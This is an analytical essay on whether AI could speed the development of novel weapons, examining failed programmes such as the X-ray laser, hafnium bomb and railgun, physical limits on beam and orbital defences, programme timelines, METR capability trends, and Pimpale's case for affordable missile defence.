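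Disabling a machine takes the least energy. A microwave pulse of 100 joules, which might stop a drone's electronics at close range, has about as much energy as a fortieth of a gram of TNT. A cyberattack uses almost no energy. An unforeseen weapon is therefore more likely to blind, confuse or disable its target than to produce a bigger explosion.

### The X-ray laser

The X-ray laser was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. It would have turned some of the energy of a nuclear explosion in space into beams that could destroy missiles. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported laser action in underground tests. In December 1983 Edward Teller told the president's science adviser that the measurements agreed closely with predictions and that the project was ready for engineering.

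A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, about a much brighter version that existed mainly in theory. He said one device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down every Soviet land-based missile. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) recounts that Roy Woodruff, the manager responsible for the work, drafted corrections to both letters. Woodruff described the desk-sized weapon as "Not impossible, but very unlikely." The laboratory's director preferred that he not send the corrections, though Woodruff did brief Nitze in person. In February 1986, 14 months after Teller's letter to Nitze, the director told a House committee that no data supported the claim.

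GAO found that Woodruff and other managers had made optimistic statements similar to Teller's, and that the laboratory's scientists disagreed about how accurate those statements were. The tests had also not settled the main question, which was how intense the beam could be. The Energy Department told Congress, in answers that GAO reviewed in 1986, that nobody disputed the laser action but that it was still trying to determine the beam's intensity. The project was over by 1992, about eight years after Teller had called it ready for engineering.

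### The hafnium bomb

A nuclear isomer is an atomic nucleus that holds extra energy and releases it slowly. A sample of one isomer of the metal hafnium takes 31 years to release half of this energy. In January 1999 Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays from a dental machine made the isomer release its energy faster. If somebody could release all the energy at once, the isomer would be a far stronger explosive than any chemical one.

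In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, Zimmerman recalls an apparent Pentagon estimate that a five-pound hafnium grenade could explode with the force of two kilotons of TNT, and he questions how a soldier could survive throwing it. The estimate was nearly three times the energy available, since five pounds of the pure isomer hold only about 0.7 kilotons.

Collins had seen an increase of a few per cent, too small to rule out chance. The increase implied that the nuclei absorbed X-rays a million times more readily than theory predicted, according to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004). Zimmerman, then a government arms control scientist, asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, for a review. JASON called the experiment "inconclusive, at best".

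In 2001 a team from three national laboratories reported that an X-ray beam 100,000 times as intense as Collins's had produced no effect. Collins replied that aluminium in the sample had blocked the X-rays that mattered. The team repeated the experiment without the aluminium in 2002 and again found nothing. Hazi (2006) reports in *Testing the Physics of Nuclear Isomers* that any effect had to be more than 100,000 times weaker than Collins had claimed. Even on Collins's own figures, releasing 2.45 units of energy would have taken about 16 units of X-ray energy.

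The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up a panel at the end of 2002 to study how to produce the isomer in quantity. DARPA budgeted $30 million over two years and later cut that by about half. Congress then barred the Pentagon from spending money on isomers, but the Energy Department supported another test. In 2006, five years after the first clear evidence against the idea, an official was still describing that test as a success, according to Zimmerman, although nobody had published the results.

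### The Navy's railgun

A railgun fires a projectile with electricity instead of gunpowder. A large current runs along two metal rails and through a sliding piece of metal between them, and the resulting magnetic force drives that piece and the projectile forward. The US Navy wanted to hit targets 50 to 100 nautical miles away with projectiles traveling at 4,500 to 5,600 miles per hour. It spent $954.6 million on the gun between 2005 and 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Lasers, Railgun, and Gun-Launched Guided Projectile* (2022). That is nearly twice the often-quoted $500 million.

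The gun worked in principle. The reference site NavWeaps lists a test shot at 2.5 kilometres per second, the highest speed the Navy was aiming for. But the rails wore out too soon, the gun fired too slowly, and it needed bulky equipment for power and cooling. The Navy paused the project in 2021, citing tight budgets, the difficulty of fitting the gun into a ship's combat system, and the promise of other weapons. By then the Navy had learned that ordinary guns could fire the same projectile at about half the speed.

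The Navy pursued the railgun for sixteen years without putting one on a ship. It had underestimated an engineering problem that somebody may yet solve, which is a different kind of error from the hafnium bomb. The Navy fired the gun again in February 2025, and Japan has hit a target ship at sea with one, according to TWZ's *Railgun Being Fired By U.S. Navy Again After Abandoning It For Years*. The Trump administration wants a railgun on its planned battleships, although Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Did The Blue Wave Just Sink Trump's Battleship?*, report that members of both parties increasingly opposed the ships even before the November elections. AI might help to find improvements such as better materials for the rails.

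### Antimatter

Uddin, who also wants the United States to invest in orbital rods, proposes antimatter missiles and wants the technology in military use by 2050. Antimatter is real. Each kind of particle has an antiparticle, and the two destroy each other on contact, releasing all their mass as energy. The difficulty is making enough antimatter for a weapon.

CERN's *Antimatter* puts the output of its production facility at about 400 million antiprotons an hour. A year of non-stop work would yield about 500 joules, enough to light a 100-watt bulb for five seconds. If CERN used all its accelerators only to make antimatter, it could produce at most a billionth of a gram a year, by its more generous estimate. If it started now and lost none, it would have 24 billionths of a gram by 2050, with the explosive energy of about one kilogram of TNT.

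Storing it would be just as hard. Antiprotons repel one another, and the largest traps hold about a billion of them, so those 24 billionths of a gram would fill some 14 million traps. Uddin describes BASE-STEP, a device for carrying antimatter by lorry, as a significant advance towards missiles. The device weighs almost a tonne and holds at most 1,000 antiparticles, which would release about a millionth of a joule if the trap failed.

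Uddin acknowledges the cost, quoting an estimate of up to a quintillion dollars per gram, but expects it to fall. No law of physics forbids that, since making a gram of antiprotons takes at least 50 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $5 million at ten cents each. But according to CERN, production actually takes about a billion times the energy the antimatter contains. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Multiplying production of the world's most expensive material* (2025) describes proposals to improve production and mentions weapons as a possible use in the distant future.

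One CERN experiment now makes 15,000 atoms of antihydrogen in a night, eight times faster than before, according to heise online's *10 Years Ago Still Science Fiction*. Closing a billionfold gap would take ten eightfold improvements, and this one sped up the assembly of the atoms, not the production of antiprotons. An antimatter weapon by 2050 is therefore extremely unlikely, however clever the designers are.

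### Antigravity

Uddin's case for antigravity aircraft is much weaker, because nobody has shown that antigravity exists in a usable form. He begins with the expansion of the universe, which seems to involve a kind of repulsion. Physicists attribute this repulsion to dark energy, but a cubic kilometre of space contains only about half a joule of it.

He also cites the EmDrive, a closed metal cone full of microwaves that supposedly pushes itself forward without expelling anything. That would violate the conservation of momentum. Careful tests at Dresden University of Technology, published in 2021, traced the apparent thrust to errors such as heat distorting the apparatus. Another of his sources proposes that an object moving at more than 57.7% of the speed of light would repel other objects. Getting one kilogram to that speed would take the energy released by about five million tonnes of TNT.

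Uddin's evidence that China is working on antigravity includes a new centrifuge in Hangzhou. A centrifuge spins things to make them effectively heavier, which is the opposite of what an antigravity aircraft needs. He also discusses a Navy pilot's report of an object that moved in seemingly impossible ways in 2004. Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't explain how the object worked or how anyone could build one.

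### What the historical record can predict

Radar, laser guidance, stealth and the atomic bomb succeeded, while the X-ray laser, the hafnium bomb and, so far, the railgun did not. The United States also allocated $4.9 billion between 1985 and 1993 to two kinds of laser and a particle beam for missile defence, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense*, and fielded none of them. That makes four successes out of ten, but the true success rate is probably lower because people forget most of the ideas that failed.

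Ten famous cases are far too few for a precise rate, but in each success somebody demonstrated the basic effect early and others could repeat it. Several laboratories confirmed fission within weeks, and the radar trial took a morning. The hafnium effect never passed an independent test. A surprising weapon idea from an AI system would deserve the same kind of testing, starting with an experiment by people who doubt it.

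Supporters of new weapons argue that past failures can make people too wary of ideas that might now work. The Congressional Research Service calls this "cold plate syndrome", after a cat that once sat on a hot plate and now won't sit on a cold one either. Lasers, for example, disappointed people for decades before they began shooting down drones. AI might also improve the odds of success by rejecting bad ideas before anyone spends money on them.

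Experts have also rejected ideas that turned out to work. In 1939 Enrico Fermi asked the US Navy to fund research into fission explosives, and Admiral Stanford Hooper dismissed him. Zimmerman had this in mind when he asked JASON to check his doubts about hafnium. But the State Department used the same history to justify export controls on isomer weapons, arguing that fission had gone from discovery to Hiroshima in under seven years. The precedent is a good reason to test a strange idea, but it doesn't show whether the idea is right.

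Uddin makes a similar appeal to history by saying that people three centuries ago would have thought aeroplanes unrealistic. But those people could see birds fly, and aeroplanes break no law of physics. Experts are much more reliable when they reject an idea because it would create energy from nothing than when they predict that nobody will find a way to make it work.

Secret programmes are a more serious gap in the record. The American F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1988. A list of new weapons compiled from public sources in 1987 would have missed one of the most important of the decade. But secrecy also hides failures, and can prolong them by keeping out the people most likely to spot the mistakes.

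## Which of these limits could AI relax, and how fast?

AI could plausibly make lasers several times as effective and interceptors much cheaper, but it cannot make a mirror focus light more tightly than diffraction allows or keep a low satellite above its target. Faster design shortens only part of a weapons programme, so the time for any improvement to reach ordinary units would depend largely on testing and manufacture.

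### Three groups of limits

Some limits come from physics, some from engineering that people can improve, and some from the way governments and companies develop weapons.

| Group | Limit | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Diffraction, for a given mirror and wavelength | Nothing |
| Physics | Orbital motion | Nothing, beyond choosing orbits well |
| Physics | Energy per kilogram | Little, since chemical explosives can improve only modestly |
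| Engineering | Laser efficiency | Better components, though even a perfect laser would need a third of the electricity that a 35% efficient one uses |
| Engineering | Cooling | Lighter radiators and heat stores |
| Engineering | Beam control | Quicker correction for turbulence |
| Engineering | Tracking | Faster choice of target and aiming point |
| Engineering | Satellite mass | Lighter structures and motors |
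| Engineering | Unit cost | Less paid design work and paperwork |
| Institutions | Testing | Fewer failed tests, and simulation in place of some |
| Institutions | Procurement | Faster reviews, if officials change how they work |
| Institutions | Supply chains | Designs that avoid scarce parts |

Physics also limits how much range better engineering can add. Suppose AI helped engineers double a laser's power, double the share of its light that reaches the focus, and make its mirror 50% wider. At the same range, each square centimetre of the target would receive nine times as much power (2 × 2 × 1.5²). But intensity falls with the square of the range, so the laser would reach only three times as far, even in perfectly clear air. A laser that could shoot down drones at 5 kilometres could then do so at 15. That would help an air base a great deal, but a laser defence against long-range missiles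 has to reach hundreds of kilometres.

Reducing mass would help more. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) mentions that NASA has begun to use AI to design complex systems. In 2023 NASA said that some of the resulting metal parts weighed up to two-thirds less than conventional ones. Most of an orbital interceptor's mass is fuel, but the fuel it needs is proportional to the mass of everything else, so cutting that mass by a third would cut the fuel by about a third too. However, metal parts such as brackets make up only a small part of a kill vehicle, and its sensors and thrusters may be much harder to lighten.

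### Aiming and correcting the beam

Machine learning will probably help lasers soonest in beam control. Adaptive optics corrects for turbulence by bending a mirror, but each correction arrives slightly late, because the air changes while the system measures it and moves the mirror. Optical engineers call the time over which the distortion stays roughly the same the coherence time. It is often only a few milliseconds. If lateness is the only error, the brightness at the centre of the spot is roughly:

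share of ideal brightness = e^(−x), where x = (delay ÷ coherence time)^(5/3)

A delay of one coherence time leaves 37% of the ideal brightness. A program that predicted the turbulence well enough to halve the effective delay would raise that to 73%. Perfect prediction would raise it to 100%, so better prediction could increase the brightness by a factor of at most about 2.7 in this case.

Around 1990, astronomers began using neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to measure turbulence. Researchers have since tried to predict it with programs that learn by trial and error, first in simulation and then on laboratory optics. Those systems handle starlight or weak test beams, but a weapon's beam also heats the air. Correcting for that heating can worsen the distortion, because sending more light through a hot patch heats it further.

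AI may also improve tracking. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have trained neural networks to recognise a drone's type and orientation in images, so that a laser can pick a vulnerable spot and stay on it. Some of the training images showed a small model drone, in conditions very unlike a smoky battlefield. The gain from faster tracking is also limited. The laser that could stop three cruise missiles in 20 seconds would stop only one more if the time it takes to switch targets fell from three seconds to one.

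### Pimpale's case for affordable missile defence

Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* makes the most detailed argument that AI could relax the engineering limits. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also predicted a tenfold fall in military costs in the shorter AI Frontiers article *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. A counterforce strike, or disarming first strike, would probably miss a few missiles, so the attacker would need a defence good enough to stop them.

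Pimpale argues that cost and production volume, not physics, held back missile defence in the past. He expects AI to take over most design, software and systems integration by the mid-2030s. With a large enough lead in AI, the United States or China could then afford defences that nobody can afford now. The parts of his plan depend on factories to very different degrees.

| Part of the plan | What AI would improve | What else it needs |
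|---|---|---|
| More accurate missiles | Signal processing and guidance software | Relatively little new hardware |
| Finding mobile launchers | Combining images from many satellites | A constellation that a state could build today |
| Finding submarines | Picking out faint signals, steering underwater drones | Satellites and drones in large numbers |
| Ground-based interceptors | Design, software and testing | Silos, materials and assembly |
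| Orbital interceptors | Design and electronics | About 100,000 satellites and the rockets to launch them |
| Lasers that pick out warheads | Laser design | Many interceptors to hit the warheads |

Only the first row depends mainly on invention. For mobile launchers, Pimpale says outright that research does not limit the basic capability.

He is more confident about solid-state lasers than about any other beam weapon, but on a short timescale he would use them mainly to tell warheads from decoys. A laser pulse boils off a little of an object's surface, and the escaping vapour pushes the object. The push slightly changes the course of a light decoy but has almost no effect on a heavy warhead. This method takes much less energy than destroying a warhead, and engineers can do most of the testing on the ground, which suits rapid development.

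The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success. Firing four at one warhead gives a 96% chance of stopping it, if the failures are independent, so the whole stock could deal with about 11 warheads. A single submarine can carry dozens of warheads. Pimpale puts the price of an interceptor at $70 million and thinks AI could help bring it down to about $3 million. But he says each interceptor also needs a silo costing about $21 million, mostly for concrete and manual labour. The combined price would therefore fall only about fourfold, from $91 million to $24 million, even though the price of the interceptor alone would fall 23-fold. He suggests housing several interceptors together to spread the cost of the silo.

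Pimpale's estimate for orbital interceptors is bolder: 100,000 of them in orbit for about $20 billion, half for launch and half for the interceptors. He assumes that each weighs a tonne and costs $100,000 to make, and that launches cost $100 per kilogram. The number of interceptors is generous. In the American Physical Society's model, stopping one fast-burning North Korean missile takes 1,600, so 100,000 could take on about 60 missiles. The weak point is the $100,000 price, which Pimpale himself calls a guess. Stein and colleagues called $1.3 million per interceptor the extreme low end, and at that price the constellation would cost $140 billion. At the Congressional Budget Office's $22 million, it would cost $2.2 trillion.

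The published accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, give a rough check on the savings. Research and development made up 28 to 48% of their spending, administration and sales 21 or 22%, and building and launching rockets the remaining 31 to 51%. If AI made research and administration free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold reduction, building and launching costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80%.

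Pimpale replies in a shorter article that much of this remaining cost is also office work, such as quality engineering, and argues that such work makes parts expensive too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its physical components may cost a few thousand. This argument is good for hardware made in small numbers but weaker for 100,000 interceptors, because mass production spreads the design cost thinly with or without AI. A $5 billion development programme would add $50,000 to the price of each interceptor, so automating all of it would cut a $1 million price by at most 5%.

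Pimpale calls production the largest technical uncertainty, because making hundreds of thousands of interceptors to a consistent standard takes practical knowledge that workers have never written down. He allows three to five years for construction. Even then, he thinks the defence could plausibly stop a weakened retaliation of a few dozen missiles, but probably not one from an intact arsenal.

### How much faster a whole programme could go

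Suppose a weapon takes ten years to reach the armed forces, four of them for design and six for building prototypes, testing, approval and production. If AI speeds up only the design, the total is:

programme length = (design time ÷ speed-up) + everything else

Computer scientists call this kind of result Amdahl's law, after an engineer who applied it to computers with many processors.

| Change | Design | Everything else | Total |
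|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| Design ten times faster | 5 months | 6 years | 6.4 years |
| Design a hundred times faster | 2 weeks | 6 years | 6 years |
| Design a hundred times faster, the rest twice as fast | 2 weeks | 3 years | 3 years |

Making design a hundred times faster instead of ten times faster saves only about four more months, while halving the time spent on everything else saves three years. Once design is fast, further savings have to come from laboratory work, testing and manufacturing.

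However, the two parts are not really separate, which is the best argument for expecting more. Suppose the six years consist of three two-year rounds of building and testing, because the first two prototypes fail. If better design made the second prototype good enough, the programme would take four years, or two if the first one worked.

Actual programmes take longer than the example. GAO found that 43 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes took an average of 11 years to deliver a first usable capability. Another 17 that had not yet delivered were expected to take about 12.4 years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on December 3, 2026, put the average at 12 years and called this too slow to keep pace with technology. If design took the same 40% of a 12-year programme, making design a hundred times faster would still leave more than seven years.

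Some delays are physical. The Next Generation Interceptor, meant to improve America's ground-based missile defence, fell 18 months behind because of problems with its motor (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*). Other delays have little to do with hardware. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on new control software for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. GAO had warned in 2019 that the developers were not acting on users' feedback. AI can write code much faster than people, but developers still have to find out what users need.

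Programmes go faster when they start with technology that already works. The Pentagon has a quicker route for new weapons, meant to take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. The F-15EX, a new version of an old fighter, started with mature ones and reached full production within five years. AI could help laboratories finish the difficult research before a programme begins.

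Some weapons have been developed much faster in wartime. The P-51 Mustang fighter first flew in October 1940, about half a year after Britain ordered it, though the Royal Air Force did not use it in combat until May 1942. In early 1991, the US Air Force wanted a bomb that could reach deep Iraqi bunkers. Engineers made the first ones from surplus artillery barrels, fitted them with an existing type of laser guidance, and had them ready within weeks. Two aircraft each dropped one on the last night of the Gulf War.

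Neither case involved AI. The bomb was quick because the barrels and the guidance already existed and the Air Force accepted very little testing, whereas there is no spare 10-metre space mirror to adapt. But the examples show that the peacetime average of 12 years is partly a choice, and a government that believed a rival was close to a decisive weapon might choose to move faster. The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon buy faster* reports that weapons use in the Iran and Ukraine wars has already drawn White House and congressional attention to the delays.

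### How fast AI research ability is improving

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of task they complete half the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. It calls this the time horizon. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It had been about an hour in March 2025. They found it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. At that rate, it would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in the autumn of 2028.

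The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% with every method tried. But an error as large as the differences between individual human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

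Research does not speed up by the same factor as models improve. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase (as reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

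A doubling is a large speed-up for a whole field of research, and Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a larger one. But it is still far below the hundredfold speed-up in the example, and AI research is unusually easy to accelerate because its experiments run on computers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and warned that other work might not have sped up as much.

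In METR's own tests, AI models do worse on tasks whose results are harder to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing which weapon to build, or deciding what a failed weapon test means, is more like designing those tests than like programming. Pimpale says that today's models often make mistakes in physical reasoning. He blames a lack of training data, which AI companies could fix if they thought it worth the money.

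Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos explain why cheap testing matters. They estimate that a small team of mathematicians might cost a million dollars to produce one long-shot idea for breaking codes, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. Suppose that one idea in a thousand works. Finding a good one costs about $1,000 on average if each test costs a dollar, but $10 billion if each test needs a $10 million prototype. A model can therefore be much more productive in cryptography than in rocket engineering, even if its ideas are equally good in both.

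### Can simulation replace tests?

Simulation already replaces some tests. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, yet its laboratories still assess its warheads every year, using computer models and smaller experiments. AI can make simulations far faster. Generous and colleagues cite an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times as fast as the usual methods, and calculate that faster computers alone would not have achieved this until 2045. If AI could similarly speed up simulations of the air in a laser's path, or the hot gas around an interceptor, engineers could try thousands of designs in the time they now spend on one.

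But both examples depend on a huge amount of past measurement. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped, and the weather model was trained on decades of worldwide records. Nobody has a comparable archive for a laser satellite. Pimpale is optimistic, but even he thinks it would be very risky never to test a complete beam weapon powered by a nuclear explosion.

Tests also measure how often a weapon fails, and that takes a minimum number of shots however clever the designers are. To be 95% confident that an interceptor works at least 90% of the time, an armed force needs 29 successes in a row. For 99% reliability, it needs 299. Cheaper hardware would directly reduce the cost of these tests. At $70 million each, 299 interceptors cost $21 billion. At Pimpale's $3 million, they cost about $900 million, although the target missiles would add to both figures.

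The Pentagon is not yet well placed to rely on simulation. GAO found that few programmes had built digital twins (computer models kept up to date with data from the real weapon) to the standard of leading companies, and that few were testing a complete digital prototype. Most of the benefit may therefore come from ordinary software that companies outside the defence industry already use.

Doing less testing also saves time, but it leaves soldiers to discover the faults. Because of staff cuts, new weapons have been reaching them with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness and survivability, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). That may be a sensible trade for a drone that costs a few thousand dollars, since an army can quickly fix the next batch, but not for an interceptor that has one chance to stop a nuclear warhead.

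### Could robots speed up the factories?

Pimpale's timetable might require better robots, though his forecast of cheaper hardware does not. Building 100,000 interceptors in four years means finishing 68 a day. SpaceX has about 10,500 Starlink satellites in orbit after about seven years of launches, an average of about four a day, though its recent rate is higher. Interceptors in low orbit last only about five years, so the factories would have to keep making 55 a day to replace them.

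A new factory starts slowly, too. If it made 1,000 interceptors in its first year, it would pass 100,000 in total in the seventh year if output doubled annually, or in the fifth if output quadrupled. So even very rapid expansion would only just fit within Pimpale's window, unless the state started with several large factories.

Robots can already do a lot when the product stays the same. The Japanese company FANUC runs factories where robots build other robots, unattended for weeks at a time. The usual obstacles to automation are setting robots up for a new product and handling parts that vary. Better AI could help with both by letting robots see what they are doing and adjust. If that worked, a factory could switch from communications satellites to interceptors in months, and the six years of "everything else" in the example might shrink by more than half.

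Tesla's experience gives some reason for caution about heavy automation. The company tried to have robots do most of the assembly of its Model 3, and Elon Musk admitted in 2018 that it had automated too much. People were better at handling awkward parts. Robots have improved since, but companies also have to build them, using motors and chips from the same strained supply chains.

Even an organisation that has made something before can fail to make it again if some of the necessary knowledge was never written down. In the 2000s the American nuclear weapons complex tried to resume making Fogbank, a secret material in one of its warheads, and the new batches did not work properly. The original process had relied on an impurity that the first workers did not know was important, and modern purification removed it. An AI system could not have found this in the old records, because nobody had recorded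 it. It might have found the cause sooner by comparing many small batches, but somebody would still have had to make them.

### Countermeasures

The same tools help those who want to defeat a new weapon, and their task is often easier. Pimpale gives the example of mobile missile launchers. An attacker builds satellites that can spot the trucks. The defender covers remote roads with tunnels of metal mesh and cloth, which takes weeks or months. The attacker adds satellites that detect engine exhaust leaking from the tunnels, and the defender seals them or switches to electric trucks. Each step costs the defender money, but the first removes much of the value of a constellation that took years to launch.

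Pimpale expects the attacker to win such a contest if its AI is much better, because it can respond to each countermeasure faster. This is convincing when the response is software, but if the attacker needs another set of satellites, it has to wait for its factories to build them, while the defender may need only cloth for its next countermeasure. He also concedes that nobody could disguise a huge constellation of interceptors, so a rival would have years of warning to build more missiles and better decoys.

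The cost comparison is also less favourable than it looks. Pimpale suggests in a shorter article that if interceptors cost $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, building interceptors becomes the rational choice. That holds only if stopping each missile takes just a few interceptors. A defence in orbit needs about 1,600 per missile, which would cost $320 million at Pimpale's price of $200,000 each, including launch. The American Physical Society estimates that one more long-range missile costs about $20 million, so an interceptor in orbit would have to cost $12,500 for the two sides to spend the same.

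Pimpale could fairly answer that he has a different case in mind, in which a first strike has already destroyed most of the missiles. If the strike destroyed 95% of them, the other side would have to build 20 missiles, at a cost of $400 million, for one more to survive. The interceptors would be cheaper, at $320 million. But if the strike destroyed only 80%, five new missiles costing $100 million would be enough, and the side building missiles would again have the advantage.
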